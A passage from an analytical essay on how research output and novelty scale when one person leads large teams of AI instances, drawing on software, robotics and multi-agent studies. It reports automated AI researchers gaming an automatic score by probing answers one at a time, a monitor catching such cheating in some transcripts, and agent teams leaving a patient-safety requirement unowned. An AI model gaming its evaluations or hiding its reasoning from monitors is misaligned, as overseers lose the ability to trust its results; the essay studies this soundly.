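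These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The amount of careful review per person therefore barely changed, as we would expect if attention were the limit. This did not cap the company's output, because the company merged more code without a reviewer's comment.

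A human lead of AI researchers could do the same. Limited attention would then limit the number of results that someone has checked, but the total number of results could keep growing.

Whether that is harmful depends on what the missing checks would have caught. At this company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the comments had rarely caught important problems, or AI reviewers caught them instead. He et al. warn that counting reversals misses many defects and gives little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

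The additional output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Developers had written much of the earlier code without the tool, so this comparison exaggerates how quickly the tool's returns diminished.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate how much of the additional code became finished software. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

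Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still require people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value near zero means that producing output takes both in fairly fixed proportions. It is a different quantity from the elasticity b used for laboratories.

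A simplified version with one stage shows what 0.25 implies. If AI work A and human work H have equal weight, output is

(½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With A and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, and multiplying A by 1,000 raises it only to 1.26. No amount of AI work can increase output by more than 26% unless people do more too. The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change this limit but not remove it.

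Other explanations could account for part of the gap between commits and releases. AI agents may save their work in smaller steps than people do, which would raise the number of commits even if they did no more work. Companies may also release software on a fixed schedule. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not. This suggests that some of the additional apps were not worth much, or that users had not found them yet.

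### What happens when AI teams grow

Even with unlimited human attention, AI instances might get in one another's way. The most useful test of this is a robotics study, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which gave each AI agent its own robot and had the agents develop control programs for physical tasks. People first helped set up automatic scoring and a way to reset each task. The agents then ran experiments and borrowed code from one another without human help.

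Mastering the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position took about five hours with one agent and about two with eight. For inserting a pin into a hole, the time fell from over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes.

The eight agents were faster than one agent but less efficient, using 16 agent-hours on the first task compared with five. If we treat speed as output, the elasticity is about 0.4 for both tasks, somewhat below the 0.57 for UK laboratories.

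No human lead took part in this stage, so the loss cannot be due to dilution of a lead's contribution or a shortage of the lead's time. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarising one another's work and less running the robots. Some of the experiments were probably also redundant, since all eight agents had the same goal. There might be no loss if the eight agents worked on unrelated tasks.

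Computing costs show a similar pattern. The robot teams used tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, at a rate that grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents and much faster at eight. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and larger teams used more per agent. A lead might still pay for more tokens to finish sooner, so neither finding limits teams to eight agents.

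Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. They did up to 81% better on financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time, but up to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

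They also fitted a formula for the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) that n agents need:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with a measured average of 7.2 for a single agent. Much of the increase comes from how the teams were organised. Teams of three averaged 11.4 turns when the agents worked separately and 26.1 when they debated. A lead who runs 1,000 instances on separate projects should not expect turns to grow according to the formula.

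Kim and colleagues also gave each team the same total budget as a single agent, an average of only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so each team member had less to work with than the single agent. A lead who adds instances normally adds computing power too. The experiment therefore helps a lead decide how to divide a fixed budget, but it does not measure what a bigger budget would add. None of the six sets of tasks was research, and the models tested are now well behind the best.

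On tasks closer to research, dividing a fixed budget often helps. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four working separately on the same total budget of money. The four agents did 10% to 21% better on average on three tasks, but no better on a fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. *From Search to Research* (2026) also found that parallel work beat a single long search on 50 tasks in financial research.

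But the teams soon stalled. In a programming contest, the four separate agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. Each agent made smaller changes, and reasoned less about them, as its record of past attempts grew.

Tan and colleagues then deleted everything except the best solution and restarted the agents from it. From the same stalled position, a team of four that shared its solutions gained 9.2% with a restart and 1.4% without one, and the restart cost less. There were only three runs, and the gains varied a lot between them. Still, a PI cannot clear students' memories of failed experiments in this way, so some losses may be much easier to reverse in AI teams than in laboratories.

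### Work that nobody owns

A team of AI instances can leave an important job undone, even though its members have no careers to protect and no obvious reason to loaf. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

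In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so more capable models are not always worse in teams.

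Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to four after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This analysis may overstate the effect, because the AI model used to identify these behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviours explained the gap on the news task much less well.

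More review by the manager or other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down what safety required.

The experiment measured which compromise teams chose, not how much they produced, and a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. But the link between strict division of labour and retracted papers in human science suggests that research can fail in the same way. A lead with 2.4 minutes per instance would probably miss a mistake that every instance had left to the others, so a person or an instance needs to be responsible for each complete result.

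### How research differs from software

Checking may take longer in research than in software. A programmer can often run automatic tests in minutes, but confirming a surprising experimental result may take weeks. Reviewers already face this problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests that a lead who produced papers at this rate would only shift the work of checking to other people.

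In other ways, research may need less checking than software. Every change to a shared program can break the rest of it, whereas a lead can ignore 99 failed experiments and read about the one that worked. The software studies also did not test one person directing 1,000 instances, since each developer typically directed a few. Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply outside software.

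Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude is more directly relevant. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the copies' solutions than they would have needed to devise the solutions themselves. The problem had an automatic score, so most of the judging was automated. The researchers got better results when they gave each copy a different, loosely described direction, so a lead may need to write only a few sentences per copy to contribute usefully.

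But the score was not enough. The copies found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If they are right, dilution may describe the lead's role better than a ceiling does. An evaluation takes the same effort to design whether nine instances use it or 9,000, so the lead's contribution is spread more thinly but does not run out. There would still be a ceiling if every new problem needed a new evaluation, or if people had to keep repairing old ones as instances found ways to cheat.

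### Could AI do the lead's work?

The most serious objection to the second premise is that AI could also choose the problems and judge the answers, so the human lead's time would no longer matter much. The AI team would then be best compared to a university that hires more PIs, and most studies found no fall in output per person in that case.

Zhou, Song and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where they put an AI leader in charge of a team of AI researchers. The leader chose a suitable approach for each researcher, read their reports, and decided which findings to pass on. On tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics chips, the average speed-up was 32% to 37% greater than with a standard AI coding system. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system in which agents check proposed experiments before they run and suggest a new direction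 when progress stalls.

AI can do some of the checking too. In a later project on ten kinds of alignment failure, Anthropic used an AI monitor to read every method its automated researchers proposed before they tried it. Claude also read about 1,600 transcripts of their work, more than one person could read in a working week, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

In these projects, people still chose the overall goal and how to measure success. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their AI leader with a human one. Anthropic cannot be sure how much cheating its monitor missed, and cautions that the monitor may work less well on future models, whose reasoning may not reveal what they are doing.

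Different AI judges may also miss the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 82% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A tenth AI reviewer may therefore add much less than a tenth person would. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after a trial at a major AI conference. 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

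AI can raise the limit on a team's output without completely replacing the lead. If checking a result takes two hours, a lead can check 20 in a 40-hour week. If AI checks every result and the lead audits a random one in 20, the same 40 hours cover 400 results. The lead can rely on the other 380 only if the audits show that AI rarely approves bad work.

An experiment could test the objection. Researchers would give the same set of open problems to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 instances of one model, with the same computing budget per instance. Some teams would have a human lead working 40 hours a week, and others would have an AI lead. Independent experts would try to replicate a random sample of the results without knowing which team had produced each one.

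If the number of sound results levelled off as teams grew under human leads but kept rising under AI leads, the limit would be the human lead's attention, and using an AI lead would have removed it. If the number levelled off at about the same team size under both, the cause would more likely be communication, duplicated work or a shortage of good problems. If it levelled off under neither, dilution would be the only part of the human pattern left, and a lead with enough money would have little reason to stop at a team of 1,000.

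## Predictions for the novelty of AI teams' research

The findings on author teams suggest a second argument, about the kind of research that AI instances would produce under one person:

1. Papers by large author teams are less disruptive than papers by small ones.
2. Team size, or the hierarchy that comes with it, causes the difference.
3. The same cause acts on AI instances.
4. A team of 1,000 AI instances will therefore mostly develop existing ideas.

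The average difference in disruption between small and large teams is tiny, and the evidence for it comes mostly from teams of one to ten authors. Even if the rest of the argument held, it would support only a weak prediction about a team of 1,000. Team size may also not cause the difference, because scientists may bring in more colleagues once an idea is ready for development. If so, a lead could put 1,000 instances to work on a strange new idea without the team's size making the work less disruptive.

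AI teams of any size could still produce unoriginal research, because copies of one model may have similar ideas even when they work alone.

### Which causes would act on AI instances

One explanation for the caution of large human teams is that a failure damages many reputations at once. An AI instance has no career to protect, and it is also cheap to run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At that price, an instance could spend a whole week on an unlikely idea for less than $700, plus the cost of its experiments.

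The person leading an AI team still has a career to protect, and so do the people who pay for the AI instances. In the 2019 study of team size, small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that caution can come from the funder. A lead who has to report progress every quarter might well give safe tasks to all 1,000 instances, even if the instances would take on riskier ones.

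Another explanation is the effort of reaching agreement. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that group work burdens AI agents less than it does people. This is plausible for time, since agents can hold a meeting in seconds. The greater danger may be that they agree too easily. In one experiment in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 30 copies of a small model solved mathematical problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. Their final answers were only as varied as 1.8 equally common answers, compared with about six when each copy reconsidered its own answer alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' answers removed most of the variety but changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

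Those problems each had one right answer, so some convergence was desirable. In open-ended research, convergence could mean dropping a good idea because most of the group had a different one.

The third possible cause, a preference for recent and popular work, seems the most likely to affect AI. A model's training data contain far more about popular methods than about obscure ones, and a lead may worsen the imbalance by telling instances to start from the best current method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude copies look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. For sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer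 over another. The researchers attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

The experiment cannot show how much of the convergence came from the model's training, because all five copies read the same literature survey, written by other agents, and could see one another's scores and code. The copies did change approach on two of the ten problems when a different one worked better, so they were not just repeating what they had read.

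### One team of 1,000 or 200 teams of five

If 1,000 instances work on one result, they form an author team larger than almost any in the disruption studies. If the lead instead divides them into 200 teams of five that write separate papers, every author team is small, so the studies' findings don't count against this arrangement.

The findings on small human teams are weak evidence that many small AI teams would produce novel research. Two hundred human teams of five contain 1,000 people with different teachers, reading habits and interests, whereas 200 teams of copies of one model might all settle on the same idea.

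The L ratio, the share of a team's authors who take leading roles, also depends on how the lead divides the instances and on who counts as a leader:

| Arrangement | Who leads | L |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 1,000 instances and the human | The human | 1/1,001 = 0.001 |
| One team of 1,000 instances and the human | The human and 200 instances | 201/1,001 = 0.20 |
| Each team of five, with the human as a sixth author | The human | 1/6 = 0.17 |
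| Each team of five, with the human as a sixth author | The human and one instance | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Each team of five, without the human | One instance | 1/5 = 0.20 |

All of these teams count as tall because their L is below the usual boundary of 0.5. Dividing the instances raises L from 0.001 to 0.17 even if the human still makes every decision, so the increase reflects only how we count. Studies of human teams also give conflicting results on whether sharing the lead is associated with more disruption, so L is a poor basis for predictions here.

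Whether an AI instance can be a leader is debatable. *The Virtual Lab*, a study led by Kyle Swanson of Stanford, had an AI agent act as PI and direct other agents in designing molecules that bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), the AI PI decided what expertise the project needed and created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. Another agent acted as critic. James Zou, who also led the research, estimates that people intervened about 1% of the time.

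Choosing a team and coordinating its work are leading roles on the list that Xu and colleagues used for human authors. But people chose the problem and set the limits on cost, and a published review of the preprint notes that they also had to prompt the system between stages and correct its errors. The AI PI cannot answer for the work as a human PI does. If it runs on the same model as the agents it directs, it may know nothing they don't, and only a few sentences of instructions make it senior to them. If a journal accepted only the human as an author, L would be 1 regardless of what the AI instances had done.

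Those few sentences can still affect what a group proposes. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals. They gave the agents roles such as senior expert or early-career researcher, and measured variety with the Vendi score. The score is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals. Human experts agreed with its ranking in 87% of comparisons.

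Groups of junior researchers without a leader had a Vendi score of 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields. Groups in which a senior expert led junior agents also produced very similar proposals, as did groups with no roles and no leader. Groups that mixed senior, mid-career and junior researchers kept more variety despite their hierarchy. Ideas can therefore converge without a leader, and hierarchy does not always make them converge. The expert groups' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the junior groups, although an AI model did the scoring.

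The same experiments suggest that adding agents to a discussion does little to increase variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which implies that the score itself rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3. Each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, so there was little reason for variety to grow in proportion to the group. Still, a lead with 21 agents would get seven proposals from groups of three and only three from groups of seven, with about as much variety between discussions in both cases.

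### How many independent tries 1,000 instances make

If instances tend to succeed and fail together, 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent researchers would. Statisticians express this as an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of instances and r is the average correlation between the results of any two. If r is 0, every instance counts in full, and if r is 1, all of them together count as one.

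*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula by comparing the variances of two averages. If each instance succeeds with probability p, the share of n instances that succeed has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent instances, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

If we assume that r is 0.3, then 1,000 instances count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. The result depends heavily on r:

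| Assumed r | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At an r of 0.3, the first ten instances therefore provide most of what 1,000 can.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption about research ideas, but measurements exist for simpler tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. Repeated answers from a single model can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*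 (2025), ten ratings by the same model counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

An open research problem allows many more approaches than a question with three possible answers, so r could be much lower for research. But Kohli also cites work on an "artificial hivemind", in which even models from different families gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended tasks. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) uses the same work to suggest that adding agents may not solve this problem.

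The effective number can mislead a lead who needs only one breakthrough, because it describes how reliable an average is. Suppose that each of 1,000 instances, taken alone, has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on why their results are correlated:

| How the instances are related | r | Chance of at least one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses an idea independently | 0 | Over 99.9% |
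| About 55% adopt one shared idea and the rest choose independently | 0.3 | 99% |
| All rely on one assumption with a 3.3% chance of being right, and each has a 31% chance of success if it is | 0.3 | 3.3% |

Treating the 1,000 instances as 3.3 independent tries gives the right answer if they all share a blind spot, because more instances will not help. It gives a badly wrong answer if about 450 instances pursue their own ideas, because it then hardly matters that the others waste their time on the same one. A lead therefore needs to know whether any instances depart from the common approach, which an average correlation does not show.

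We can also use the formula to compare one large team with many small ones. Suppose the 1,000 instances are divided into teams of five, and r is 0.3 within each team. If the correlation between teams is also 0.3, the instances still count as only 3.3 independent ones. They count as about 19 if the correlation between teams is 0.05, and about 455 if it is zero. The benefit of small teams therefore depends almost entirely on whether the teams differ from one another.

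### Keeping AI teams apart

The simplest way to make teams differ is to give them different starting points, but experiments with this have had mixed results. Anthropic's nine copies of Claude did better when each started with its own vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas, although they still closed almost three times as much of the performance gap as the method tuned by people.

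Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried something similar a few months later with teams of five copies. The task was to stop a model from complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". Some teams received no human idea, some received one shared by all five copies, and others received five, one per copy. Each setup had seven runs.

The researchers sorted every proposed method into one of eight families and measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all recent methods belong to one family and three bits when all eight are equally common. Teams with five human ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families, and teams with one began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families, and the extra ideas had not improved the results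 of the teams that had them.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement, including the model, the task and how specific the suggestions were. In the later experiment, the copies also had a literature survey to work from, which might have provided the variety that the suggestions were meant to add.

Convergence may also be the right strategy when a score shows which method works best. Across the ten problems, how broadly a team searched did not predict how well it did. In a single test on sycophancy, copies that could not see one another's results achieved 17% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for copies that could, though repeated runs varied by more than this difference. A lead who wants the best score on a known problem may therefore benefit when every copy adopts the best-scoring method. The same habit would be harmful in a search for new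 problems, where no score would show that a neglected direction is better.

A lead can also require novelty. In two further runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted a method only if an AI judge that had searched the literature rated it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Methods from experienced human researchers averaged 36 and 41, so even the ordinary AI methods were rated about as novel as the human ones. The model that filtered the proposals was also one of the three that rated the winners, which probably exaggerates the gain. On the main score, the novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In a separate test of conversational behaviour, the novel method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

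A filter like this takes little of the lead's limited time and, unlike a list of 200 separate directions, does not depend on one person's imagination.

Changing who talks to whom can help too. When agents in Chen, Tong and colleagues' experiments wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, their discussions began with the most variety. Dividing a group into subgroups sustained more criticism in the later rounds. With o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, but the agents' roles also differed in that comparison.

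*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents first propose radically new ideas without much concern for usefulness and then refine the most novel ones. The AI teams were more creative than human teams. This result is more encouraging for a lead with one team than for a lead with 200, whose teams could all arrive at the same creative idea.

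### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

The largest study of AI and the breadth of research concerns human scientists who use AI tools, not AI teams. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. *Nature* later accepted a version of the study with data up to 2025.

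Hao and colleagues measured breadth by converting each paper into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content, then comparing the range of content in samples of papers that did and didn't use AI. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as many researchers working on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

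Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Using AI may therefore benefit individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. The same could happen with human leads if each gets the best results by assigning AI instances to a popular problem.

The AI papers covered less ground, even though they had 19% fewer authors on average. If small teams reliably explored more widely, we would expect the opposite. The more likely explanation for the narrower coverage is that AI methods need data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most in areas where data were abundant, and that a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

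The study shows an association, which may exist because scientists who prefer data-rich topics are more likely to use AI. It also does not show that science has become narrower overall, because AI papers may add to other research without replacing it. Most of the study period came before large language models, and the most common methods included older techniques for classifying data and recognising images. An AI instance that can read a forgotten paper or propose an experiment depends less on large datasets. But if a lead gives instances only problems whose answers a computer can test quickly, they will crowd into those areas for much the same reason.

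### AI results that opened new directions

The best counter-evidence comes from tasks without a score. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested Station, a system in which six agents from three model families choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. They gave the agents the main question from each of three recent papers that a leading AI conference had selected for oral presentation, withheld the findings and disabled web access. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts.

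Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of these parts on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates tasks to others, rediscovered 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2, which is also centrally coordinated, rediscovered 14.4% to 20.6%. All the systems had the same amount of time for experiments.

This seems to support independent agents over a single lead, but the systems differed in other ways. Station mixed models from three companies, whereas each version of the other systems used models from only one. Station also had a supervisor agent, which made each of the other agents propose a direction and stick to it for a minimum period, and it regularly prompted agents to reconsider whether their work was important. Without the supervisor and the prompts, the share of findings Station recovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That was still three times the best result of any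 centrally coordinated system on the task, so these two features explain only part of the advantage.

The supervisor mainly stopped the other agents from abandoning a hard question for an easier one. It could not run experiments or publish papers, and it did not choose the other agents' topics. The L ratio cannot distinguish this kind of leadership from handing out tasks.

Rediscovering a human finding shows that agents can reach results that experts value, but not that they can go beyond what people have already found. Du and Chung therefore also gave the agents two questions with no paper whose findings they were meant to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data. The agents proposed a new explanation for why this transfer sometimes fails and found a way to restore it. On both questions, some of their findings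 closely matched those that human researchers published after the models' training data ended.

Each of these questions had only one run, and Du and Chung picked out the promising findings by hand. The agents spent much of their effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting, and they often missed findings that required building on an earlier discovery. But they did discover new things without a score to guide them, which a strong version of the argument would not predict.

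*The Virtual Lab* is weaker counter-evidence, though it produced a physical result. Its agents decided to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, instead of the more usual antibodies. Two of the 92 designs bound better to recent variants of the virus while still binding strongly to the original. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, John Pak, who helped lead the study and whose laboratory tested the designs, called the agents' method "quite creative" but also "very reasonable".

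But *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that the agents modified four known nanobodies. This is a useful development of existing work, much as the argument predicts. The review of the preprint also points out that nobody compared the team with a single model given the same prompts, so the result does not show that the team made the work more creative.

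Du and Chung note that AI systems have also solved major mathematical problems and discovered faster algorithms. A proof that settles a famous, long-standing question can redirect a whole field, so an AI team in such a field could be highly disruptive without choosing an original problem.

### What we can measure before the citations arrive

Disruption scores take about ten years to settle, so papers that AI teams publish in 2026 will not have reliable scores until about 2036. By then, the models that wrote the papers will be long out of date.

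Researchers can measure the variety of a team's ideas within days. AI instances leave a record of everything they try, including the failures that human scientists rarely publish, and the distinct approaches can be counted with a Vendi score or entropy. Researchers could run 200 teams of five on the same open problem with the same budget, letting the teams read one another's results in one condition and isolating them in the other. If the isolated teams' ideas were as similar as those of the teams that shared results, the likely causes would be the model and its instructions, and the lead should use different models or different starting points. If the isolated teams' ideas were much more varied, the lead should delay sharing.

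Ideas can vary widely and still be bad, so experts could also rate a random sample of results for originality and importance, without knowing which arrangement produced them. Researchers could repeat Du and Chung's test with other papers that appeared after a model's training data ended.

Researchers can measure the age and popularity of a paper's references as soon as it is published. Wu and colleagues used these measures to find that large human teams rely more on recent, well-known work. The measures are easy to manipulate, because a lead can tell AI instances to cite older papers. Within a few years, researchers could also check whether the papers that cite an AI team's work cite one another, which Hao and colleagues regard as a sign of an emerging field.

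Once reliable disruption scores are available for AI teams' papers, they may be harder to interpret than those of papers by human teams. If 200 teams under one lead cite one another's papers but not the older sources behind them, they will raise one another's scores without displacing any earlier work.
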